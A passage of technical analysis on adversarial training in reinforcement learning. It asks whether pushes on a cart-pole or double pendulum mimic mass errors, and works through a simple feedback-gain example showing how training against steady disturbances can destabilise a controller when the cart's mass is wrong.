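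In the cart and pole, whether a push can have the same effect as a wrong mass depends on where the adversary applies it. Without friction, a force on the cart, like the one in DRAC's CartPole, can do so. Lee and Lee's adversary pushes sideways on the pole, which also turns the pole directly, so it cannot produce the motion that a wrong mass would cause. Damping in the hinge, which their simulation includes, does not generally change this, because a single force would have to match two accelerations at once.

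In Pinto and colleagues' version, the adversary can also push up or down. A force along the pole does not turn the pole and only pushes the cart, very weakly when the pole is nearly upright. When the pole leans 2 degrees, the adversary would need about 11 newtons along the pole to have the same effect as a 0.4-newton push on the cart.

CoDRA's success with most of the wrong masses on the double pendulum therefore probably has another cause. The agent may have learned to keep the poles close to upright with small corrections. A wrong mass has little effect near upright unless the agent pushes hard, so such a policy would spend little time in states where the mass matters. This would help with moderate errors but fail once an error is large enough to let the poles swing out, which may have happened with the heavy upper pole.

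But a policy can also reject pushes by reacting strongly, and then it depends more on the model being right. Suppose x is the unwanted speed of a cart with mass m, and the next speed is

x′ = x + (u + w)/m

where u is the agent's push and w the disturbance. The nominal mass is 1 and the policy is u = −kx. Under a steady push w, the speed settles at w/k, so an agent that meets only steady pushes in training has a reason to make k larger. With k = 1.5 the remaining speed is a third lower than with k = 1. If the real cart is 30 per cent lighter, however, each step multiplies the speed by 1 − 1.5/0.7, or about −1.14, and the cart swings back and forth ever faster. With k = 1 the factor is −0.43 and the cart settles.

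Training against an adversary that can vary its push would have given the agent the safer policy. If w can be anything between −d and d at every step, the speed can reach 2d with k = 1.5 but only d with k = 1. The best policy against such an adversary is k = 1, which is stable for any mass above half the nominal one. In this example, training against pushes can protect the agent from a wrong mass or make it more vulnerable to one, depending on the pushes it meets in training.

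Moving the adversary's pushes from the pole to the cart in Lee and Lee's experiment could show which explanation is right for their pendulums. If an agent benefits because the pushes act like a wrong mass, the move should improve the results of the mass test on the single pendulum. If it benefits from staying close to upright, the move should affect those results much less.
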